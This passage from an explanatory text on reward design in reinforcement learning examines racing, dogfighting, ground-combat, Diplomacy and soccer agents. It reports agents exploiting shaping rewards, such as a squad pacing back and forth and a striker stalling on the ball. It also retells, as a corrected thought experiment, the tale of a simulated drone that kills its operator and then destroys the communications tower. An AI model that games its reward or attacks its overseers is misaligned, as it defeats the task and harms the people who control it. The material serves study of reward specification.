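A retired competitive player helped the team identify a few decisive situations on each track. The team started the agent in random variations of these situations and in ordinary driving with zero to seven opponents nearby. At Sarthe, the decisive situations were the crowded start, the slipstream pass and the final chicane, a tight sequence of bends. Simple control programs steered some opponents along chosen paths, such as the left side of the road. When the agent lost control during an evaluation at Sarthe, the team saved the moment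 just before it did and used it as a starting point for training.

The agent could forget a practiced skill from one stage of training to the next, because it learned from random samples of stored experience and the mix of situations in those samples varied by chance. The team solved this by storing each kind of situation separately and fixing its share of every sample.

### Choosing one policy from thousands

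Even after performance had levelled off during training, successive policies differed slightly, with one better at the slipstream pass and another at the chicane. The team saved thousands of them. They first discarded any policy that another beat on the trade-off between lap time and infractions, then ran the rest through a fixed set of races and skill tests. A committee studied the rankings and videos, and its favourites raced one another in a tournament. The finalists then raced human test drivers, whose opinions counted in the final choice.

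This procedure applied human judgement that the reward did not contain, but it took a lot of work. *Composing Efficient, Robust Tests for Policy Selection* (Morrill, Walsh and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way to shorten it. The method runs a small group of policies on every available test, then searches for a few tests whose weighted average predicts the full score. It can draw N combinations of a policy and a set of test weights and minimise the prediction error on the worst k of them, rather than the average error. The smaller set of tests should then remain accurate for an unusual policy, or if the game's designers later decide that leaving the track matters more. But it can only approximate the results of the full set, so it can't reveal a weakness that none of the original tests covers.

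### July and October 2021

Four copies of the agent raced four of Japan's best players on 2 July 2021. Finishers scored 10, 8, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, with double points in the final race at Sarthe. The agents won the first two races, but the humans took first and second at Sarthe and won the event 86–70. The Sarthe positions imply that the agents led 40–38 before that race.

After the hurried correction for aggression, the agents were too timid. "We actually lost the race because [we] were not aggressive enough", Michael Spranger of Sony AI told Digital Trends. Yet in July they still received two collision penalties and a warning, while the humans received one penalty, so describing the agents by a single level of aggression would be misleading.

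Sony AI's *The Race to Turn a World-class AI into a World Champion* (2022) traces the agent's weaknesses mainly to training rather than to the new collision penalties. One clue was that the fastest lap of the Sarthe race came from an agent driving alone after a spin. When the team placed an opponent about 60 metres ahead in a test, the agent slowed down even though there was no danger. Its stored experience contained few situations with a car 30 to 75 metres ahead. It relied on an input that showed only whether any car was within 75 metres, and gave too little weight to the exact distance.

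Another agent had braked when Tomoaki Yamanaka, one of the human drivers, overtook it on the last lap. The opponents it met in training had been too slow to pass it back, so it had little practice at defending its position. Both problems involve situations that training did not cover well enough. The reward may also have contributed by making the agent cautious around other cars.

The spin had a different cause. The July agents used one policy for driving alone and another for traffic, and the software switched between them mid-corner. The traffic policy could not handle a car travelling that fast on that line.

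For the rematch on 21 October, the team trained a single larger network for both conditions and removed the misleading input. They added practice at catching distant cars, faster training opponents, and tests for unnecessary slowing and for braking when overtaken. They also made small changes to the reward. This time the agents won 104–52. Because the team made all these changes at once, it's impossible to tell from the score which mattered most.

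The agents also had the advantage of starting first, third, fifth and seventh. If every car had held its place, they would have won 88–68. But they gained places in all three races, and one recovered from last place to win at Sarthe after colliding with a human driver in the first chicane. The agents received two penalties for excessive contact in that race, and the humans received one penalty and two warnings.

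The published driver comments date from July and are mostly about speed. Igor Fraga, who raced against the clock, said the agent could carry more speed into a corner without losing any on the way out. Takuma Miyazono, from the human team, felt "a kind of friendly rivalry".

Six races against the same four people are a small sample. The agents knew the tracks and cars, and could sense vehicles behind them as precisely as those in front. They also reacted in 23 to 30 milliseconds, far faster than a person, although versions the team retrained with delays of up to 250 milliseconds still set superhuman lap times at Maggiore.

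Wurman and colleagues acknowledge that the agent's strategy was weak. It passed at the first opportunity, even if that gave its opponent a chance to pass it back. It also tried to overtake cars that were about to slow down for a penalty. The discount factor may be partly responsible. It was 0.9896 per tenth of a second, so a reward ten seconds away counted for about 35% of its value, and one a minute away for about 0.2%.

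### Taking the parts away

The team also retrained the agents with parts of the design removed. Without the off-course penalty, the share of laps within the track limits at Maggiore fell from 98% to 90%, and the average lap was 0.6 seconds slower, so the penalty improved speed as well as compliance with the rules.

Removing some or all of the collision penalties made the agents notably more aggressive at Sarthe. The researchers counted "questionable collisions", a rough estimate of contact that might bring a penalty. They also asked test drivers and stewards, who judged these versions much too unsporting.

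Another experiment measured team scores in four-against-four races, where 19.5 points is a tie. The opponents were a slightly weaker version of Gran Turismo Sophy.

| Training | Average team score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 19.7 |
| No opponents on chosen paths | 19.4 |
| No slipstream practice | 18.6 |
| No slipstream practice, all experience stored together | 16.7 |
| No passing reward | 14.9 |

The passing reward mattered most. Slipstream practice added only about one point, so a team looking at this score alone might have dropped it. But in a separate test of the slipstream pass, agents given the practice learned the skill more reliably.

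### After the championship

Later versions had to do more than win. Polyphony Digital wanted the agent in Gran Turismo 7 to be a good example of racing style, and Wurman told Digital Trends that his team had encouraged it to stay between the lines. The original agent sometimes put two tyres on the grass, which was legal because the game counts a car as off course only when three or more tyres are off it. Ma and colleagues list a later reward that penalises the time that even one tyre spends off the course.

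The same reward again penalizes the agent for collisions it is judged to have caused, with a penalty that scales with the squared difference in velocity. It also keeps the constant penalty for any contact, which had closed the loopholes in 2021.

GTPlanet's *How Sophy 2.0 is Different, and What Comes Next* reports that the original agent did badly outside the one car it had trained in, so the developers gave it more data to help it drive many cars. For the next version, they added information about how players had tuned their cars and a training scheme that adapts when the agent struggles with part of a race, according to GTPlanet's *Gran Turismo Sophy 2.1*. Separate research reduced the agent's dependence on exact data about the track and other cars. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (2025) notes that such data are hard to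 obtain in the real world.

Ma and colleagues tried to automate reward design. They gave a language model the one-sentence goal of winning races while obeying the rules and showing good sportsmanship. It wrote several candidate rewards, and the researchers trained an agent on each of the most promising. A second model compared the agents using video and driving data, a person commented on the best one, and the cycle repeated. In three of ten attempts, the final agent's average finishing position against the game's built-in drivers was better than Gran Turismo Sophy's. All ten final agents stayed within the limits for contact and time off course, but only three of ten did when a language model gave the comments instead of a person.

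Those limits measure sportsmanship only roughly. Time in contact counts a long, gentle rub more heavily than a short shove that spins another car. The researchers also kept only the middle half of each agent's 100 races, ranked by performance, so a policy that drove terribly in one race in ten could still look well behaved.

The researchers then took two of their poorer rewards and adjusted only the weights until the rewards correlated almost perfectly with one that had produced an excellent agent. In one case, the retrained agent finished higher but collided more often.

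## Simulated dogfights and what a 5-0 score measured

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, ran the AlphaDogfight Trials from autumn 2019 to August 2020. Eight teams trained agents to fly a simulated F-16 fighter in a *dogfight*, a close-range fight between aircraft that can see each other. The trials ended a year before Gran Turismo Sophy first raced people and, unlike those races, had no stewards to penalise rough tactics. On the last day, the winning agent, from a small company called Heron Systems, beat an experienced Air Force pilot 5–0.

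The trials aimed to earn fighter pilots' respect by showing that an agent could quickly learn basic manoeuvres, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020). Colonel Dan Javorsek, the programme manager, said the agent had beaten the pilot "in this limited environment". Those limits strongly affected how the agent fought.

### What counted as a hit

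*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes the contest from the perspective of Lockheed Martin, the runner-up. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built the simulation on an open-source model of F-16 flight. Each agent received the exact position, velocity and orientation of both aircraft. A fight lasted up to five minutes. An aircraft lost if its health reached zero or it dropped below 1,000 feet, the *hard deck* that represented the ground.

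The aircraft had no guns in the usual sense. Each did damage whenever it held its opponent inside a narrow cone in front of its nose, 3,000 feet long and reaching one degree to either side. This spared the developers from teaching an agent when to pull the trigger, a skill for which training data are very sparse, as Heron's lead developer, Benjamin Bell, explains in Aviation Week's *DARPA*. At a distance of d feet, the damage per second was

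$$D(d) = \frac{3000 - d}{2500} \quad \text{for } 500 \le d \le 3000, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

A second of accurate aim at 1,000 feet therefore did twice as much damage as a second at 2,000. The direction of the attack made no difference, so a shot from in front counted as much as one from behind.

Air Force training rules require pilots to stay at least 500 feet apart, a distance called the safety "bubble", and forbid them to fire from more than 135 degrees off the target's tail, where 180 degrees is head-on. The simulation enforced neither rule, and Javorsek said both aircraft routinely broke them. An agent got no benefit from aiming at its opponent from closer than 500 feet, but there was no penalty for flying that close.

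### The head-on pass

Suppose two aircraft fly straight at each other at 500 mph each. They close from 3,000 feet to 500 in about 1.7 seconds. They take equal damage if both aim perfectly; otherwise, the one that keeps its nose closer to the target has the advantage. The nerve to hold course also matters, because at a steady closing speed, an aircraft that turns away at 800 feet instead of 500 gives up about 23% of the damage available in the pass.

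Heron's agent fought this way. It turned towards its enemy at once, flew at it while doing damage, and veered off at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision, according to the Center for Public Integrity, an American non-profit newsroom. Against the other teams' agents it scored 213 kills and was destroyed 16 times. Bell credited its smooth aim for this record. The agent adjusted its controls about ten times a second, while many rivals seemed to adjust theirs fifty times a second. In nose-to-nose passes it kept doing damage during the fractions of a second when the aim of Lockheed's agent slipped.

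The human pilot, call sign Banger, had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16 and had graduated from the Air Force's weapons instructor course. He flew with a virtual-reality headset and replica controls, so he didn't feel the g-forces of a real turn. His display pointed towards the opponent when he couldn't see it and flashed red when he was taking damage. He could also change his tactics between fights, while the rules barred the agents from learning during the event. Even so, he never managed a shot of his own. The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020) quotes him as saying that he lost a lot of his health in the initial turn.

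Five fights against one person are a small sample. An agent with a true win rate of 55% would win all five about one time in twenty. Lockheed's agent also beat a graduate of the instructor course 5–0, so the matches against people could not distinguish the best agent from the second best.

### A reward that faded at close range

Pope and colleagues explain why Lockheed's agent lost to Heron's in the final. Lockheed's agent seldom survived the first nose-to-nose exchange, though Heron's usually had little health left afterwards. Lockheed's agent landed 7% more shots but from farther away, so each did less damage. Inside 800 feet, it tended to stop attacking and manoeuvre for a better position in the next exchange.

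Pope and colleagues suspect a change they had made to give the agent more practice at shooting. Fights often ended almost as soon as one aircraft had the other in its cone, so the team gave both aircraft ten times their normal health during training. Preparing for the next pass makes sense when an enemy can survive many of them, but the agent kept this habit in a contest where the first pass often ended the fight. It also had no information about the opponent's health, so it could not tell when one more shot would win.

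Their published reward formulas suggest another cause, which they do not mention. Lockheed's agent had three separately trained policies and a *policy selector*, a network that chose among them ten times a second. The selector's reward was mainly a bonus for having the enemy in its sights and a penalty for being in the enemy's. The table gives both values for a head-on pass with both aircraft aiming accurately.

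| Distance | Damage per second in the contest, to each side | Selector's bonus | Selector's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 feet | 0.40 | 5.0 | −5.0 |
| 1,200 feet | 0.72 | 4.9 | −5.0 |
| 1,000 feet | 0.80 | 2.5 | −5.0 |
| 800 feet | 0.88 | 0.1 | −5.0 |
| 600 feet | 0.96 | 0.0 | −5.0 |

The bonus almost disappears at 800 feet, where the contest's damage was close to its highest, while the penalty stays at full strength. (The printed formula for the penalty has two minus signs, which would make it a bonus, but the text describes a penalty.) A well-trained selector would therefore break off at about that distance, as Lockheed's did. In Pan and colleagues' terms, this is a wrong measure, because the designers wanted damage but rewarded something that matched it only at longer range.

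Lockheed had consulted fighter pilots about its rewards. One of the three policies learned to seek the "control zone", a position behind the enemy from which the enemy cannot shake off its pursuer. Pope and colleagues argue that their agent could be a trustworthy co-pilot where self-preservation matters most. They are promoting their own product, but their argument has some merit, because their agent was more cautious at close range and the contest put cautious agents at a disadvantage.

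### Flying into the ground

Heron's agent had its own weakness, which its earlier results didn't show. Bell says his team had really been in first place since shortly before the first trial. Yet he told Aviation Week that in those earlier trials its agents were "hard-decking almost 50% of the time in defensive situations", meaning that they sank below the minimum altitude and lost without being shot down.

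An aggressive agent can have this fault and still lead the rankings, because it seldom has to defend. As with any edge case, its average score falls sharply only if an opponent learns to force it to defend.

The reward supplied with the simulation counted only the damage an agent dealt, which may help explain why the crashes happened in defence. An aircraft with a good chance of a shot lost future reward by hitting the ground, but one trying to escape had little reward to lose. This resembles the driving rewards under which a car that crashed lost only the rest of its journey. The teams could write their own rewards, however, and if Heron's already penalised crashes, poor training is the likelier explanation.

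Heron made zero crashes its goal for the last trial. Host reports in *Heron Systems turns focus to small UAVs after DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials win* that the company replayed its agent's flights and held debriefs with a subcontractor to find such performance problems. Banger tested the repair in the fifth fight by drawing the agent down towards the hard deck. The Next Web describes him dropping to 13,000 feet, and for a few seconds the agent could not bring its nose down far enough to aim. It then got behind him again and won. This one fight suggests that the agent no longer crashed half the time, but a crash rate of 10% could easily have gone unnoticed.

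Other teams had the same trouble. One of the four finalists crashed three times on the last day. Lockheed biased the starting altitude low in a quarter of its training fights and penalised its agent for approaching the deck. In 300 test fights against three opponents, the version it entered won 191 and lost 57. None of the losses came from hitting the deck, and eight of the wins came from an opponent hitting it.

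### A league of 102 agents

Host reports in *Heron Systems' AI defeats human pilot in US DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials* that the first trial set the teams against five adversary programs from the Johns Hopkins laboratory. An agent that practised only against those five could have learned tricks that worked on no other opponent. Heron instead trained against a league of 102 of its own agents, which had different rewards, ways of controlling the aircraft and kinds of neural network.

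Varying the rewards matters because an agent's reward influences which situations it seeks. An agent that earns more for close shots will charge, and one that loses more for taking damage will run and turn, so the agent in training has to deal with both. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues got a similar effect in simulated driving by giving every driver its own random reward weights. Bell believes the league made Heron's agent robust enough to beat any opponent, including the human, though Heron has not published a comparison with an agent trained without the league.

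Heron's training took about five weeks and at least 4 billion training examples. (Aviation Week also speaks of billions of dogfights, but it puts the agent's experience at 30 years, which leaves room for fewer than 16 million fights of a minute each.)

Lockheed trained its agent against 30 opponents as well as through self-play. It more often chose opponents the agent was doing badly against, but kept each one's share between 0.2% and 11.7%. The lower limit kept the agent in practice against opponents it had already learned to beat. Lockheed also recorded results for each opponent separately. If an opponent kept forcing the agent into the ground, the team knew it needed a policy with better low-altitude tactics.

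### Was it a good shot?

The 5–0 score may have rewarded a shot that trained pilots avoid for good reason. The 500-foot rule prevents collisions in training, but the Center for Public Integrity points out that it is also useful in combat. A pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly through the debris and wreck an engine. The contest also gave an agent full credit for a win however little health it had left, even though 90% damage would seriously impair a real aircraft.

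Banger, however, said that the training rules build habits that make pilots uncomfortable steering so close to another aircraft or shooting from in front (a high-aspect shot), and that the agent exploited this. In a real fight the rules would not apply. With an autonomous aircraft beside him and a single enemy ahead, he said, "I would love to have it take that high-aspect gunshot on the enemy."

The two readings partly disagree about the price of losing an aircraft. Let an enemy aircraft count for 1 and one's own for c. Heron's record against the other agents is then worth 213 − 16c, which is positive as long as c is below about 13. If debris also destroyed the attacker after one kill in ten, there would be some 21 more losses and the limit would fall to about 6. A commander might set c near 1 for a cheap uncrewed aircraft and far higher for one with a pilot inside, so the same tactic could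 be excellent for the first and reckless for the second. (Agents that play Diplomacy and soccer have also traded safety for a better average.)

Banger's argument is stronger on the rules than on the physics. Debris is dangerous under any rules, and an aircraft in combat has to find its enemy with imperfect sensors before it can keep its nose within one degree of the target. The trials showed that a learned policy could aim an F-16 more precisely than an expert when it had exact information about where everything was. They did not test whether its head-on attack would still be worthwhile if it had to estimate the enemy's position or if a close kill could bring down the attacker too.

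### Live flights and a drone that never flew

The trials were a preliminary to DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme, which aimed to build pilots' trust in automated dogfighting. The pilot would become a kind of battle manager while software flew the aircraft. Pope and colleagues note that ACE culminated in live flights with full-size aircraft.

The test aircraft was the X-62A, a modified F-16 based at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Learned programs began flying it in December 2022, and in September 2023 it flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA announced these flights in April 2024. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the program off, but did not have to during the dogfights. The team started with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose passes in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other, four times the training distance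 that the simulated agents had ignored. DARPA did not publish a score. The flights tested whether a learned policy could manoeuvre hard near another aircraft without endangering anyone, which the AlphaDogfight score did not measure.

A much more alarming story about military reinforcement learning, which spread in 2023, described a simulation that never took place. At a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London that May, Colonel Tucker Hamilton of the US Air Force spoke of a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. In his account, the drone killed its operator when the operator withheld permission to attack, and when its trainers penalised that, it destroyed the communications tower instead. The Society corrected its conference report in June, after Hamilton told it that he had misspoken and that the story was a thought experiment. The story illustrates an incomplete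 reward, but it is not evidence of how any trained agent has behaved.

### When a good shot misses

In AlphaDogfight, an aircraft that aimed its cone correctly always did damage, so luck played no part in shooting. Luck did affect the missiles in *Calculated Moves* (Toubman, 2020), where pairs of simulated fighters were trained to attack a single opponent at long range. Each missile had a *probability of kill*, the chance that it would destroy a target it had reached, and this chance fell as the missile flew farther.

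The obvious reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Averaged over enough fights, it equals the chance of winning, so it ranks tactics correctly. But Toubman's agents had only 100 to 150 fights in which to learn and adjusted their tactics after each one, so the difficulty was learning from so few noisy results. A well-judged shot with an 80% chance of success earns nothing one time in five, which teaches the agent to avoid it, while a poor shot with a 30% chance earns the full reward three times in ten.

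Toubman's remedy was to reward the expected outcome of a shot. During training, a missile that reaches its target does no harm and the fight continues as though it had missed. The shooter's team receives the missile's probability of kill, multiplied by whatever remains of a total reward of 1. If the first missile has a 10% chance, it earns 0.1 and leaves 0.9. If the second has an 80% chance, it earns 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and leaves 0.18. In general, if P_n is the probability of kill of the nth missile, its reward is

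$$r_n = P_n \prod_{m<n} (1 - P_m)$$

This is the probability that every earlier missile misses and the nth one hits. The earlier missiles include those from both sides, so a team's rewards add up to its chance of winning given the shots both sides took. The average reward is the same as under the win-or-loss reward, but the reward no longer depends on whether individual missiles happen to hit.

Toubman compared this with the win-or-loss reward and with a hand-weighted one that gave three-quarters of its weight to winning and an eighth each to missile use and time. Winners earned more for winning quickly with few missiles, and losers earned a little for holding out longer and firing more. The table shows the final win rates, each averaged over 150 training runs.

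| Opponent's tactics | Win or loss | Hand-weighted | Expected outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 71.5% | 72.8% | 79.2% |
| Close range | 64.5% | 61.0% | 72.3% |
| Evasive | 57.1% | 57.4% | 68.3% |
| Mixed | 60.9% | 58.6% | 66.0% |
| Average | 63.5% | 62.5% | 71.5% |

In an earlier test with a simpler missile model, Toubman, Roessingh and colleagues found gains of 10 to 19.4% over the other two rewards (*Rewarding Air Combat Behavior in Training Simulations*, 2015).

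The hand-weighted reward did no better than the crude one, and Toubman blames the two extra considerations. The arithmetic of the learning method adds a detail. The agents chose from a stock of ready-made rules, each with a weight that governed how often they used it. After a fight with reward r, the weights of the rules they had used changed by

$$\max\left(100\,(r - 0.5),\ -25\right)$$

A losing team could earn at most 0.25 from the hand-weighted reward, and the formula gives −25 for any reward from 0 to 0.25, so the credit for losing well never affected what the agents learned. The extra considerations could only reduce the increase for a win, from 50 to somewhere between 25 and 50.

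Some of the improvement in the main result may have come from stricter treatment of mediocre tactics instead of from the removal of luck, and the experiments do not separate the two. Under the win-or-loss reward, the weight of a tactic that wins with probability p changes by 50p − 25(1 − p) on average, so it grows whenever p exceeds one-third. Under the expected-outcome reward, it grows only when p exceeds one-half, assuming that the tactic leads to the same shots each time.

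The method also requires the true probability of kill, which is available in a simulator but not in a real battle. The agents were meant to become sparring partners for pilots in training. Toubman and colleagues acknowledge that training calls for realistic behaviour, while all three rewards favour optimal behaviour. They chose optimal behaviour because it is easier to measure.

### Newer combat simulations

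In *ACE*, a recent Italian master's thesis about a dogfighting simulator of the same name (unrelated to DARPA's ACE programme), Greco warns that badly structured rewards can produce agents that orbit safely or chase without ever attacking. As Greco made the simulation more realistic, the results became more sensitive to reward details and starting conditions.

*AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) shows something similar in simulated ground combat. The US Army project aims to suggest plans to the leader of a small unit within six hours, using one desktop computer. In its first test, a squad of about ten simulated soldiers had to find and destroy an enemy squad of the same size. The reward gave 5 points for destroying the enemy squad and 0.45 for each enemy killed, and deducted 5 for losing the friendly squad and 0.50 for each friendly death. Each decision that brought the squad closer to the enemy added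 0.002, and each that took it farther away subtracted 0.0008.

| Training run | Average reward | Enemy kills per episode | Friendly losses per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.75 | 0 | 0 |
| No bonus for exploring | 8.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Slower learning | 1.77 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Shorter horizon | 8.66 | 0 | 0 |
| No reward for individual kills or losses | 2.04 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The three runs with the highest rewards made no kills. (The last run's total isn't strictly comparable, because its reward had fewer terms.) Corbett attributes the failure to agents settling too early on a locally good policy. The weights made that easy, because the only positive reward available without kills, for getting closer, could add up to 10 points over a 5,000-step episode, while wiping out ten enemies earned 9.5. A step forward and a step back together earned 0.0012, so the squad could also gain a little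 reward by pacing to and fro. Potential-based shaping would have removed that gain.

Like the Stalkers that farmed shields before winning, the squad would still have earned the most points by destroying the enemy at the end of a long approach. But the discount factor was 0.99 per step, which reduces a victory 1,000 steps away to about 0.004% of its value, so the squad had almost no incentive to work towards a fight that far off.

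Black and Darken (2025), in *A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach*, avoided some of this difficulty by giving the learned policy less to do. In their ground-combat game, played on a hexagonal grid, a learned "manager" chose where each group of three units should go, and hand-written scripts moved the units and did the fighting. Against an opponent that used only scripts, this combination averaged a score of 490. A fully scripted side averaged −0.9, and a learned policy that controlled every unit averaged −603.

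Black and Darken attribute the last result to the size of the problem and limited training, and all the agents were still improving when training stopped. The reward may also have contributed. It replaced any negative score with zero before scaling it by the side's surviving strength. If a unit gained 30 points in one step and its side lost 80 in the next, the net result was −50, but the reward included only the gain, although the loss slightly reduced later rewards. The manager's reward had the same cut-off, but it applied to the total score between two of the manager's decisions, so gains and losses could offset each other first.

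The combination's score of 490 is also weak evidence of how it would perform in unfamiliar battles. Each agent trained on a repeating set of ten layouts. Black and Darken then tested it with the same random seed, apparently on the same ten layouts, against the same scripted opponent. Even so, the average score ranged from 13 for one set of layouts to 692 for another.

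## Diplomacy and soccer agents that trade safety for a better average

A dogfighting agent that attacks head-on risks its own aircraft for a better chance of a kill. Meta's agent for the board game Diplomacy took similar risks with the countries it played, in games against people and under a scoring rule that people use.

In Diplomacy, seven players each command a European power before the First World War. The map has 34 supply centres, and a player who takes 18 of them wins. All players reveal their orders at the same moment, and they can rarely get far without help from a neighbour. In the "no-press" version they may not talk, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves. Many games end in a draw. A common rule then gives player i, who holds C_i centres, a share of the win:

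$$\text{score}_i = \frac{C_i^2}{\sum_j C_j^2}$$

Seven equally good players would average 14.3% each.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe the agent Diplodocus in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. Self-play alone can produce habits of cooperation that no human shares, so they subtracted a penalty from the expected score when a policy strayed from one that imitates human games. They trained one version, Diplodocus-Low, with simulated players that included some with almost no penalty, and another, Diplodocus-High, with a larger penalty.

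Both versions entered a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that an agent was present but not which player it was. The table shows some of the results, with one standard error. Ranks are by Elo, a rating that also accounts for the opponents' strength and the starting country.

| Player | Games | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
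| Diplodocus-High | 50 | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Best-ranked human | 13 | 25% ± 6% | 2 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 50 | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| A human who played often | 57 | 22% ± 3% | 5 |
| BRBot, trained to beat an imitation of human players | 50 | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA, trained by self-play without human data | 50 | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

Bakhtin and colleagues say the margins of error are too wide to prove that Diplodocus is better than the best humans. They claim only that it plays at least as well as the experts in this group.

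### A German navy and an abandoned England

In the collection by Dharna and colleagues, Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Meta's other Diplomacy agent, Cicero, describes how Diplodocus played as Germany. Germany is traditionally a land power, but Diplodocus built fleets and sent them to attack Scandinavia. Fleets are nearly useless for defending Germany, so the plan depended on France leaving the weak western border alone. Most French players did, because they didn't see a naval Germany as a threat.

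Playing as England, Diplodocus once gave up its entire homeland. A player can build new units only at home, so this looked likely to lose the game slowly. Diplodocus later fought its way back and finished in a very strong position.

Zijlstra says experienced players learn not to commit like this. They hang back, find out which neighbour seems friendly and then attack alongside that neighbour, which makes their results more consistent. He now pushes for Scandinavia and Iberia when he is under attack, and for a long time this helped him match the agent's results in one tournament. He suspects that the full German opening would raise his average, but he still won't play it because he hates "the idea that I could be throwing away a game".

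These are one player's recollections of memorable games, which tend to be the ones where a gamble paid off. The tournament results allow a rough check, because multiplying a standard error by the square root of the number of games gives the spread of the individual scores. That spread is about 28 percentage points for each version of Diplodocus and about 23 for the human who played 57 games. So the agents' results seem to have varied more, though rounding in the published figures could account for the difference.

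Bakhtin and colleagues also asked three experts to review the agents' games without knowing which agent was which. One called Diplodocus-Low exceptional, and another called it very strong. The third called it very weak because it kept abandoning its own position for adventures that usually failed. Each expert saw a different set of seven games per agent. With a standard deviation of 28 points, an average over seven games has a standard error of about 11 points, so the experts may have disagreed partly because the agent's luck varied between sets.

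The first expert summed up Diplodocus-High as "practical" and "boring". Its average was as good as Diplodocus-Low's, which suggests that at least some of Diplodocus-Low's extra risk did not improve its average.

### Why the average favours a gamble

Training on expected return optimizes the average score, regardless of how much scores vary. A policy that scores 50% in half its games and 0% in the rest averages 25%, so it ranks above one that scores 24% every time. Diplomacy's scoring rule adds a second incentive to take risks, because it squares the number of centres a player holds.

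Suppose that a player can hold six centres safely, or can gamble on ending with either twelve or none, with equal chances. Both plans average six centres. If the other six players divide the remaining centres equally, the scores are

$$\text{safe: } \frac{36}{36 + 130.7} = 21.6\% \qquad \text{gamble: } \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{144}{144 + 80.7} = 32.0\%$$

The gamble is worth taking as long as it succeeds slightly more than one time in three.

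Some Diplomacy events instead split a draw equally among the survivors. Under that rule, the safe plan earns 14.3% if everyone survives. The gamble earns the same when it succeeds and nothing when it fails, for an average of 7.1%. An agent trained under that rule would have good reason to defend its homeland. Diplodocus trained under the sum-of-squares rule, which the tournament also used, so its risk-taking doesn't show that the reward was wrong.

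### Playing from behind

The right amount of risk can also change during a match. Suppose a soccer team has a few minutes left and there will be at most one more goal. Cautious play gives it a 5% chance of scoring and a 2% chance of conceding, while bold play gives it a 20% chance of scoring and a 30% chance of conceding. The table shows the expected league points, with 3 for a win and 1 for a draw.

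| Current score | Cautious | Bold |
|---|---|---|
| One goal behind | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Level | 1.08 | 1.10 |
| One goal ahead | 2.96 | 2.40 |

A reward for goal difference would favour caution in every row, because bold play loses 0.1 goals on average and cautious play gains 0.03. A team that followed it would play cautiously until the final whistle even when losing 1–0. A reward for league points favours the right choice in all three rows without any special treatment of risk, as long as the agent can observe the score.

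Mankowitz, Tamar and Mannor (2016), in *Situational Awareness by Risk-Conscious Skills*, tested a related idea in RoboCup, a simulated soccer league. A striker faced a goalkeeper for up to 150 steps, with its team either losing 0–1 or winning 1–0. It chose whether to move to the ball, shoot or dribble, and learned how hard to kick when dribbling. At each step it received a positive reward if its team was winning and a negative one otherwise. Shaping rewards encouraged it to move to the ball, dribble when far from goal and shoot when close.

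Instead of maximising the average total reward W, Mankowitz and colleagues maximised the chance that W would reach a threshold β, which they set to 1:

$$P(W \ge \beta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}(W \ge \beta)\right]$$

The right-hand side is an ordinary expected return for a different reward, which is 1 at the end if the total has reached the threshold and 0 otherwise. The agent also has to observe its total so far, because that total determines whether it still needs to take risks.

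| Results over 100 test episodes | Behind, threshold | Behind, expected return | Ahead, threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | 74.3 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Episodes that ran out of time | 1.0 | 47.0 | 90.3 |
| Average length in steps | 70.0 | 107.3 | 142.3 |
| Average reward | 6.3 | −0.3 | 3.9 |

When its team was behind, the threshold agent kicked the ball hard up the field, slowed down near the goal and shot. It lost the ball to the goalkeeper in 21 episodes out of 100. When its team was ahead, it dribbled slowly until it passed the threshold and then stood on the ball to waste time. It lost the ball in about 7 of those episodes out of 100. The agent trained on expected return also ended up standing on the ball, collecting small shaping rewards while its team was losing.

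In the last row of the table, the threshold agent's average reward was 6.3 and the losing agent's was −0.3, so an agent that really maximised expected return would have played like the threshold agent. Expected return therefore did not make the losing agent too cautious. As Mankowitz and colleagues say, the agent had settled on a locally good policy, which makes it another undertrained agent misled by its shaping rewards. The threshold helped because the agent could not reach it with shaping rewards alone and had to look for goals. Mankowitz and colleagues did not report an expected-return agent for the winning position, so the experiment doesn't show whether such an agent would also have wasted time.

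### Scoring the worst games

A threshold suits a match with a clear winner. Where no natural threshold exists, researchers often use *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, which is the average of the worst share of outcomes. If α is that share and q(u) is the return that separates the worst share u of episodes from the rest, then

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha q(u)\,du$$

For the worst 5% of 100 games, testers sort the games by return and average the lowest five.

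Suppose a bold policy scores 30 in 90 out of 100 games and 0 in the other ten, while a steady policy scores 25 in 98 games and 0 in two. The bold policy has the higher mean, 27 against 24.5, but its worst five games average 0. The steady policy's worst five games, two zeros and three scores of 25, average 15.

| Games counted | Bold | Steady |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27.0 | 24.5 |
| Worst 50% | 24.0 | 24.0 |
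| Worst 20% | 15.0 | 22.5 |
| Worst 5% | 0.0 | 15.0 |

The two policies swap ranks at exactly 50%, so the designer's choice of α works much like a reward weight. A wrong choice can favour the wrong policy.

A small α can also make the measure useless. *DipLLM* (2025), a paper on a later Diplomacy agent, reports wins, survivals and defeats separately. In its tests, Cicero, playing without its usual search, had a respectable average score of 20.8% but was defeated in 29.4% of its games. A defeated player scores nothing, so the worst 5% of games average zero for Cicero and for any other agent defeated in more than 5% of its games. The measure can't rank these agents, so the defeat rate would be more informative here.

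### What caution costs

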